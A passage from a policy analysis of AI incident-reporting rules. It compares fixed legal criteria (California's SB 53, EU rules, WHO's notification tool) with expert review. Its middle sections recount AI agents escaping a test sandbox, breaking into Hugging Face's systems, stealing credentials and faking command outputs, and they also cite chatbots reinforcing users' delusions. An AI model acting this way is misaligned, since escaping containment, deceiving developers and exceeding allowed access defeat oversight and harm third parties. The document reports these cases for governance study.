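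They also require less paperwork when the threshold for reporting is lower. A duty to send a few lines can cover a wide range of events, while the narrow categories in today's laws could trigger more demanding disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest that the amount of supporting documentation should depend on the severity of the incident. They add that, unlike some other kinds of regulation, reporting imposes a cost on companies only when an adverse event occurs.

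Judging how serious an event is takes far more information than a first notice contains. For the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen anything similar. Authorities often will not know which details they need until after a serious event, so Arnold and Llerena would give them investigative powers. They also want state agencies to share what they learn with the federal government and close allies, so that reports reach offices that can act on them.

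### Near misses and the first report

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would require companies to report near misses as well as harm. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. A report on it may reveal what prevented the harm. They would make reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event. Software that tends to misread stop signs would be a hazard until it caused a car to run one.

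The line between a hazard and a near miss is harder to draw for a chatbot. If a model tends to recommend twice the safe dose of a drug, that tendency is a hazard, and each wrong answer that a customer happens to ignore is a near miss. A popular model could produce thousands of near misses before anyone fell ill, and the developer would know about very few of them.

Dixon and Frase also list nine components that a report should contain. The table applies them to the case of the woman whose companion chatbot encouraged her delusion about a former colleague. The last column shows what the chatbot's maker could enter on the day her sister sends in the conversations.

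| Component | What it records | Possible entry on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident, on the sister's account |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, public interest, rights or psychological | Psychological; economic, from lost wages |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical and other contributing factors | Unknown |
| Severity factors | Remediability, level of severity, distribution, exposed population, duration, optionality (whether people could opt out) and frequency | Duration of about ten weeks; most others unknown |
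| Technical information | Documentation of the system, model and data | Documentation the maker already holds |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards | Nearly all of it |
| Entities and individuals | Companies involved and people affected | The maker, the model's developer, the woman and her former colleague |
| Incident response | Mitigation, shutdown or other steps | None yet |
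| Ethical impact | An assessment with a UNESCO or OECD tool | Not yet done |

The maker can fill in enough of the form for an authority to ask other companies about similar conversations. Most of what a panel would need to judge severity is still missing, and Dixon and Frase accept that some entries will have to wait for an investigation. The form is worth sending even while the severity fields are blank.

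Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting at first cover only narrowly defined, high-severity events, with voluntary reports for everything else. They argue that broad criteria overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports and make real threats harder to find. The agency can widen the criteria once it has built up capacity, as the FDA did with Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medical products.

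Gailmard and colleagues' narrow list is still wider than California's. It would include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", so the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify even without an injury. They disagree with Dixon and Frase mainly about near misses, and practice in other industries mostly supports their position. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Nuclear power is a partial exception because it requires reports on failed safeguards.

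Voluntary reporting depends on companies being willing to take part, though. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, has worked well for decades. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because competition already makes developers reluctant to share technical information. A voluntary channel for near misses might therefore receive reports mainly from the most careful developers.

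### Whether authorities would drown in reports

Evidence from hospitals suggests that the 1 in 100 figure is realistic. In one study cited by Wei and Heim, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but Wei and Heim warn that setting the threshold for reporting too low can overwhelm a reporting system.

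The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them all would occupy nearly 600 people full time. The aviation system received about the same number over almost fifty years, roughly 40,000 a year, and its staff regularly send warnings back to the industry. They can handle a large volume more easily because they look for recurring hazards and do not have to rule on how serious each event was.

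Making reports optional would cut their volume, but regulators could lose useful reports too. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers send 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. Without that requirement, the agency might lose most of its information.

Exemptions meant to exclude harmless events can also exclude harmful ones. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their data-breach laws, presumably because a thief could not read the data. Kesari, whose 2023 study Wei and Heim summarise, found that companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. Kesari also found that a duty to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent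 on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. These duties were backed by the threat of enforcement, so the results are weaker evidence about reports that carry no penalty.

AI developers' software automatically flags suspicious conversations and actions, and Sidhu and colleagues note that people then have to check large numbers of alerts. Hospitals do not have this problem. If every alert triggered a report, the developer would pass the checking on to the authority. To be workable, a low threshold for reporting has to apply only to events that someone at the company has looked at, even briefly. That gives the company some discretion, so an auditor would need to sample the alerts it dismissed.

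One way supporters of early reporting would reduce the burden is to keep the first notice very short. Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice if a fuller report would get in the way of fixing the problem, with the rest to follow once the event is over or when officials ask for it. If agency staff could sort each notice in three minutes, 10,000 notices would take 500 hours, and staff could spend most of their time on the few hundred that looked worrying.

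Periodic reports can cover less urgent events, especially those that matter as a pattern, such as a slow rise in complaints about dosage advice. Arnold and Llerena think many events need no immediate response from the authorities, perhaps including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But reports also serve as early warnings, and other companies that store test answers or access keys would have wanted to know about the agents' methods within days.

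Finally, companies can report similar events together, and Arnold and Llerena would also let them remove identifying details. Combined reports can reveal a pattern, but they can also hide one. Until 2019, the FDA let some medical device makers file summaries that did not appear in its public database. Journalists found that more than a million incidents had been reported this way since 2016, including thousands of surgical stapler malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen only a small fraction of the stapler malfunctions. An AI authority could avoid this by requiring every summary to state how many people were affected and by publishing the totals.

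### Protecting companies that report early

A company that reports before it knows what happened may give evidence to its regulator and to people who want to sue it. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes separating reporting from liability in the EU AI Act, as aviation does, and setting up independent investigators. The paper warns that if the same bodies operate, regulate and investigate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The American aviation reporting system avoids this partly because NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

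Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, under which a company that reports promptly and openly escapes punitive enforcement unless it was wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. This might make companies less careful, since Kesari's results suggest that the threat of enforcement does some good. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals need different designs. One compromise would be to protect what a company reports on time but punish it for anything it conceals. The woman with the companion chatbot could still sue its maker if the safe harbour covered only penalties from the authority.

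The trigger can also discourage careful risk assessment. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, it has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments.

### OpenAI's request to California

California considered a lower threshold for reporting, but amendments to the SB 53 bill in 2025 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. After the Hugging Face break-in, the state's emergency office said the event had not met the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed that nobody in the state or federal government could tell how often similar events had happened at companies that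 kept quiet.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

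The definition would cover events before anyone had established harm, because it uses the word "could". In other respects it is much narrower than Arnold and Llerena's. It fits the Hugging Face break-in closely, but it would leave out an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring and a model that gave unexpected help with a biological weapon. Only the developer learns what its monitoring finds, unless the law requires the developer to report it.

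OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called OpenAI's account of its support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

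In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the new rules could become a "moat" shielding OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules' protections might be needed anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned the governor that young companies often cannot afford compliance costs that large ones can. The moat argument applies more to continuous monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than to a duty to send short notices. SB 53's computing threshold also excludes most start-ups, unless lawmakers lower it.

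OpenAI requested its amendments too late in the year for them to have much chance. Lawmakers finished their session within two weeks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026), and do not appear to have adopted them. In December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, lawmakers were seeking a review of it, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). On the first day of the new session, they introduced several AI bills, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. A draft federal law could override some of these bills because it would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

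## Do fixed criteria catch the incidents that matter?

California's emergency office said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. This counts against California's criteria, but against fixed criteria in general only if nobody could reasonably have written criteria beforehand that covered such an event.

### The break-in and who noticed it

For the July 2026 test that led to the break-in, OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards on two models to measure their full hacking ability. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they had reached the internet by 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems, collected credentials for several of its internal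 services and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's security team found and stopped the intrusion. When the company disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had notified law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab.

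OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July the staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the breach, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

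OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR's investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the May and June signs.

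People can reasonably differ about how bad the outcome was. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Delangue saw no malicious intent. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, but OpenAI found no wider damage there. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that people would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage if a foreign state had done the same thing. An authority responsible for frontier AI would surely have wanted to know about the incident in either case.

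### Testing the event against California's law

Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories in California's law require harm that did not occur. A theft of model weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody took a frontier model's weights in this incident. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, but that category also requires a death or injury.

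The category for catastrophic risk comes closer to fitting. The statute mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, so the agents' conduct was of the right type, but the damage was far below the statute's figures for a catastrophe. A prosecutor could argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise without a full catastrophe, but would still have to show that this break-in had foreseeably risked losses of that size.

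The remaining category, for deceptive models, requires three elements: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, it does so outside a test designed to elicit them, and catastrophic risk materially increases.

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to try to pass its test. This looks deceptive, but they may have just been using every means they could find to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some agents had faked command outputs, which strengthens the case for deception, although the fakes it found appeared to be small tests.

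The increased risk is probably the hardest element to show. Agents that can attack a company unaided could do more damage than agents that cannot, but Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in AI capability increase the potential for damage. They also think an event with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. OpenAI's announcement offers some evidence of increased risk, since the company treats the incident as a sign that hacking skills measured in tests carry over to real systems. But the statute requires the deception to demonstrate the risk, and most of the evidence of danger here comes from the hacking.

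KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena think the law's application is unclear. The two sides differ over what "this behavior" means in the phrase "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED apparently took it to mean hacking, in which case the exclusion would apply, because OpenAI had set up a hacking test and the agents hacked. Arnold and Llerena take it to mean the deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well agents could exploit flaws in a controlled setting and, as far as the lawyers know, never planned for an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

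The lawyers' reading fits the text better because the only behaviour the clause mentions before that point is the use of deceptive techniques. KQED's article also describes a test that was designed to elicit misbehaviour. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to try to escape from a closed environment and send a message out, and it did. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but had not asked them to escape.

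If KQED is right, a developer does not have to report deception by its agents during any hacking test, whereas on the lawyers' reading a similar break-in would be reportable if the deception were clearer and the danger more obvious. The emergency office's conclusion is consistent with both readings, because an event must meet every element to qualify.

Requiring all three elements also makes a report less likely than requiring any one of them. Suppose a company's lawyers think each element is 60 per cent likely to apply, and treat the three as independent. The chance that all three apply is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. A company that reports only when it probably has a duty to would not report, even though its lawyers think each element probably applies. Arnold and Llerena would instead make either deception or loss of control sufficient, but not necessary, for a report.

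### Ten incidents and eight criteria

One break-in says little about how fixed criteria perform on other kinds of harm. Gomez and colleagues tried a set of them on ten incidents. They started with 27 possible factors from AI laws, incident databases and older reporting systems, and reduced these to eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor takes them in order:

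1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor of that?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of a model? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor considers them together.
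5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level severity scale?
6. Do countries need to coordinate to contain the incident's spread across borders?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Has a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may share?

"Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response. "Alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. For each incident, the team asked which criterion would have caught it and what evidence would have been available at different times. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

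| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of real people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Pattern and spread across borders |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
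| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern and spread across borders |
| A coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Weakness that other agents may share |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
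| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funds a propaganda campaign that uses generative AI | Escalate | Pattern and severity |
| A Russian network of more than 280 websites plants propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern and severity |

The criteria escalated five incidents, classed two as alerts and discarded three. They worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable AI cause. The near-miss criterion also worked well. In one near miss, security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes, but the company secured it within hours of hearing from them, so the actual harm was low. If someone had used the tokens stored there to move money, the severity could have reached level 4 or 5.

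Some of the discarded cases are more troubling. The military case would have been the most severe of the ten, and the team suggests at least recording such cases or referring them elsewhere. The ricin case would have been escalated immediately if investigators had confirmed that AI helped, but the police and OpenAI held the evidence. The team raises the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases, because discarding them treats a lack of evidence as a finding.

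The paper explains two of the escalations inconsistently. It attributes the results for the deepfakes and the psychological harm to the combined severity of each case once assessors treated it as a pattern. But it also reports that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the criteria had no way to combine those scores.

The team's longer companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, resolves most of this. It attributes both escalations to spread across borders and calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for such harms. The detailed record for the deepfakes fits that account, since their combined severity was 3 and the case was escalated because it involved at least twelve jurisdictions. The record for psychological harm does not quite fit, because it gives a combined severity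 of 4, citing deaths and hospital stays, while the main text puts both cases below that level.

The two papers also state the escalation rule differently. The shorter paper requires both level 4 severity and spread across borders, while the companion paper's flowchart requires only one of them. Under the stricter version, the deepfakes would have led to an alert at most, so the total of five escalations depends partly on which version an assessor uses.

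A number can also make a judgement look more objective than it is. To assess permanent damage, the team proposes a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible) at each of four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring the previous state of society. Assessors start with the worst score that the early reports could support. For the planted propaganda, developers could block known websites fairly quickly, but retraining every affected model would be extremely expensive. Two assessors could probably agree on whether a developer had blocked a website, but they would have no record they could use to check a score of 0.6 for lost public trust.

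The test has other limits. Ten incidents cannot represent every risk, and two of them overlap, because one of the Russian cases is part of the other. Gomez and colleagues applied criteria they had written themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements. Nobody had independently decided which incidents ought to escalate, so the results do not give an error rate. The team also tested its own criteria for an international response, not the EU or Californian definitions, so its conclusions about those laws come mainly from comparing their wording with the test results.

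### Four causes of missed incidents

Gomez and colleagues attribute missed incidents to four features of current laws. One is the requirement for confirmed harm, which excluded the Hugging Face break-in from three of California's categories. By contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. A similar criterion for AI would rely on what someone can observe at the start, such as an agent outside its test environment.

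But a threshold that doesn't require harm can still be a poor one. Before the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent activity but had not alerted the police. According to the companion paper, the case had not met OpenAI's internal threshold of a credible and imminent risk. That threshold allowed for a warning before any harm occurred, but someone still had to judge whether the risk was credible and imminent.

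Another cause is that the laws assess events one at a time. A single Grok image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the team puts millions of them at 4 or 5, though its detailed record of the case gives only 3. EU banks already have to combine related failures. For AI, the team would group incidents by three kinds of shared cause:

- **Technical:** the incidents involve the same model, dataset or other component.
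- **Capability:** different models behave in the same harmful way, such as flattering users' delusions.
- **Contextual:** the incidents involve the same kind of product or the same group of people.

Grouping incidents needs a time limit, but the team's limits of 30, 60 and 90 days caused problems. Investigators linked the Russian incidents months or years after some of them had happened, too late to combine them. A longer limit would help only if somebody had the evidence. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found these campaigns.

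A third cause is that nobody can test some legal terms in practice. Before a developer can apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, someone has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one and find signs of an infringement in the developer's data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is also hard to test, because the developer usually cannot see what happened to the user. California's casualty and damage thresholds are easy to test but very high. In the team's example, a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users falls below both.

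Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes for the legal terms before an incident happens. For a recruitment tool, a result that fails the four-fifths rule could prompt a report. A company could calculate this without first getting a legal opinion, though failing the rule would not prove unlawful discrimination.

The fourth cause is that current laws treat ongoing conditions as events. A lower threshold or a clearer definition is not enough to fix this, because an ongoing condition doesn't happen on a particular date.

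### Reporting a change from the baseline

To convey the scale of the problem, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's published estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The companion paper puts the number above 560,000 and mentions only psychosis and mania. The higher figure implies about 800 million weekly users (800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000).

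The estimate of 560,000 people does not show how many are worse off because of ChatGPT. Many of them would have been ill without it, and some may have used it to look for help. Lawsuits and clinical reports do describe deaths and hospital stays linked to chatbots, but this figure does not support the team's description of standing conditions as harms that are already happening.

It is also nearly impossible to settle that question from individual conversations, because a psychiatrist can rarely say whether a particular patient would have become ill without the chatbot. Researchers could instead test whether people who have a certain kind of conversation fall ill more often than similar people who do not.

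If developers had to file a report whenever such harm existed, they would file one every week, and the reports would soon be of little use. But if they never had to report it, the authority would not learn when things got worse. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose reporting abnormal changes from a baseline. Banks already monitor fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance.

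Suppose the baseline is 0.07 per cent of 800 million users, and a developer must report any week in which the figure is more than 10 per cent above it. The threshold would be 0.077 per cent if the rule applied to the rate, or 616,000 if it applied to the number of people.

| Situation | Weekly users | Rate | People | Rate rule | Number rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 million | 0.07% | 560,000 | No report | No report |
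| An update makes conversations worse | 800 million | 0.08% | 640,000 | Report | Report |
| The product grows | 1 billion | 0.07% | 700,000 | No report | Report |
| The rate rises while users leave | 700 million | 0.08% | 560,000 | Report | No report |

The rate is a better sign that the product has changed, and the number is a better measure of how many people may need help. An authority could require reports on both.

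The baseline can drift. Suppose the developer compares each week with the average of the previous twelve, and the rate rises by 1 per cent of its value every week. Each new figure is then less than 7 per cent above the average, so the 10 per cent rule never applies. After a year the rate has risen by about 68 per cent, from 0.07 to nearly 0.12 per cent, and the number of people from 560,000 to about 940,000. If the developer also compared each week with a fixed starting date, the rule would apply in the tenth week.

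Changes in measurement are harder to handle. Software picks out the worrying conversations, and it makes mistakes. If a new version wrongly flagged one more user in every 10,000, it would add 80,000 people, the same increase as in the table's second row. The developer would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and keep a sample that an outside clinician could check.

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers and authorities first agree on categories of harm, then replace occasional studies with continuous monitoring, and only then set tolerances. They draw on international banking rules, which had to standardise types of loss before supervisors could compare banks.

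AI companies do not yet measure risks to users in a common way. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", which includes distorting a user's sense of reality. It found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the prevalence increased between late 2024 and late 2025. An authority would want to know about such an increase, but it could not compare Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted people, and they were looking for different things.

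Until there are agreed common tolerances, each developer in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal. An official baseline can also make the starting level of harm seem acceptable. A company with a steady rate of 0.07 per cent would never have to report a change, even if a safer design could halve that rate. The authority would therefore also need regular figures on the rate itself, and would have to judge separately whether it was tolerable.

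### Badly chosen criteria and the limits of fixed criteria

Fixed criteria failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in mostly because they were poorly chosen. Gomez and colleagues assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, and the break-in was not among their ten cases. But their companion paper recommends immediate escalation when AI systems or networks of agents evade their developer's control, which describes the break-in well. OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it stopped the tests once it understood what was happening, but that argument is weak for the days when it did not know where its agents were.

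A duty to report whenever an agent reaches the internet from an environment meant to block access would leave less room for argument. It would have applied around 26 May, about six weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face. But it would also produce more reports of harmless events.

Discretion did no better in this case. On 27 June, people with access to the evidence considered the agents' activity and let the test continue. They were on-call staff making a quick decision, so their choice is weak evidence of what an independent panel would have done. But OpenAI is responding partly by developing criteria in advance, with triggers for attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and evasion of another company's security controls, and a set response for each level of severity.

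The same report also contains the best evidence that fixed criteria can miss serious incidents. OpenAI found that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. Drafters could have foreseen an escape from a test environment, because researchers had warned of one for years. It would have been much harder to foresee hundreds of agents setting up a message board and sharing stolen credentials on it. A criterion based on crossing a boundary works because it does not depend on such details, but it would miss new behaviour that does not cross a defined boundary.

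Legal terms that an outsider cannot check against facts are hardly a fault of fixed criteria, because they don't work as fixed criteria in the first place. The deception category has the disadvantages of both methods, because its wording calls for expert judgement but the company makes that judgement itself, before any outsider has seen the evidence. Assessing events one at a time is also a drafting choice, although someone still has to decide whether two incidents share a cause.

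Missing data would hinder expert reviewers too. Without the developer's logs, a panel could not detect a rise in troubling conversations any better than a numerical rule could. Gomez and colleagues conclude that better triggers will achieve little until authorities have usable data and agreed definitions. For standing conditions, a published baseline is probably more useful than a panel, which would struggle to notice a change from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent by reading individual cases.

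Fixed criteria have a deeper problem with harms that nobody knows how to compare. The severity scale in the test gave a sexualised image of a child the same score as one of an adult, and it had no rule for deciding whether level 3 harm in several categories amounted to level 4 overall. Drafters could add extra weight for children, or a rule that three scores of 3 make a 4. Both would be value judgements, and Gomez and colleagues accept that harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, tend to get more attention than humiliation or dependence. Writing the weights down in advance lets people argue about them in public, but they may still be wrong for a case that nobody anticipated.

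## Do expert reviewers agree with one another?

Experts can consider a case on its merits even if no drafter anticipated it. But if two qualified panels would reach different verdicts on the same file, a company's duty to report depends partly on which panel it gets. Laws that rely on words such as "serious" have the same problem. Researchers in public health and medicine have measured how much experts disagree by giving several of them the same cases and comparing their answers.

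### Agreement beyond chance

A raw percentage can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers read the files on the same 100 AI incidents and sort them as follows:

| | Second reviewer: serious | Second reviewer: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: serious** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **First reviewer: not serious** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. However, each reviewer calls 20 per cent of the incidents serious. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both say "serious" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "not serious" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance alone would produce 68 per cent agreement. Kappa, the usual correction, is the agreement they achieved beyond chance as a share of the most they could have achieved:

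kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Under one common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary. The table also shows that when one reviewer calls an incident serious, the other agrees only half the time, which may matter more to a company.

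The raw percentage of agreement is more misleading when serious incidents are rare. Suppose two reviewers assess 100 incidents. Both call one incident serious and 97 not serious, and they split on the other two, one each way. They agree on 98 per cent of the incidents, but when one reviewer calls an incident serious, the other agrees only half the time. Most complaints about AI products are probably minor, so a review board could report very high agreement even if its members often disagreed about which incidents were serious.

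### Deciding which outbreaks to report

The closest parallel to a duty to report AI incidents is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". Officials decide using a one-page flowchart, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, which combines a fixed list with questions that call for judgement.

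Four diseases are on the list: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). A country must report even a single case of any of them. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
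4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If officials answer yes to any two of the questions, they must notify WHO. If not, they reassess the event when they know more. For some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always go through the questions, but whether they must report still depends on the answers.

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a WHO-funded test of how consistently officials used the tool. The researchers sent ten invented events to the office in each country that handles notifications, and 142 countries replied. The events included a pneumonia that killed health workers, arsenic in drinking water and injuries from an accidental explosion. Seven international experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated an answer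 as the standard only if at least five experts gave it.

On six of the ten events, between 76 and 91 per cent of countries agreed that they had to notify WHO. On the other four, countries were close to evenly divided, with 54 to 60 per cent giving the most common answer. The median level of agreement across all ten was 78 per cent.

These percentages are not corrected for chance, and they measure the share of countries in the largest group, which is higher than the rate at which two countries agree. If everyone outside the largest group gave the opposite answer, two countries picked at random would agree about 66 per cent of the time on an event with 78 per cent consensus (0.78² + 0.22²). With 55 per cent consensus, they would agree about half the time, as they would if they answered at random.

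Agreement was high when the facts were clear, and almost nobody disputed that heavy arsenic contamination was serious. Countries disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue cases, and Haustein and colleagues concluded that complete consensus on that case would require a numerical threshold for seriousness. Countries also disagreed about whether a bacterium resistant to every antibiotic was "unexpected", since doctors had expected for years that resistance would grow.

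Some disagreement would have remained even with better-qualified people. On 9 of the 36 judgements about the four questions, fewer than five of the seven experts gave the same answer. The experts also disagreed about whether a country should report an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

Countries using the fixed list did not all agree either. One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which countries must always report, yet at least 9 per cent of them did not say it had to be reported. And 64 per cent of countries broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, mostly, it seems, by answering yes to two questions and then deciding not to notify. If countries had followed the rule strictly, they would have reported more of the events that the experts considered minor, without catching significantly more of the ones that mattered.

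Many officials wanted firmer criteria. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 of the same national offices for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012). Half said that case-number thresholds for particular diseases would make the tool easier to use, and two-thirds wanted more worked examples for training.

Ten invented events are too few to show how well the tool works on real ones. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) therefore applied it to 175 past outbreaks. One investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight whether each outbreak had been of international concern, without knowing the investigator's answers or one another's.

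| | Experts: of international concern | Experts: not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: notify** | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| **Tool: do not notify** | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| **Total** | 46 | 129 | 175 |

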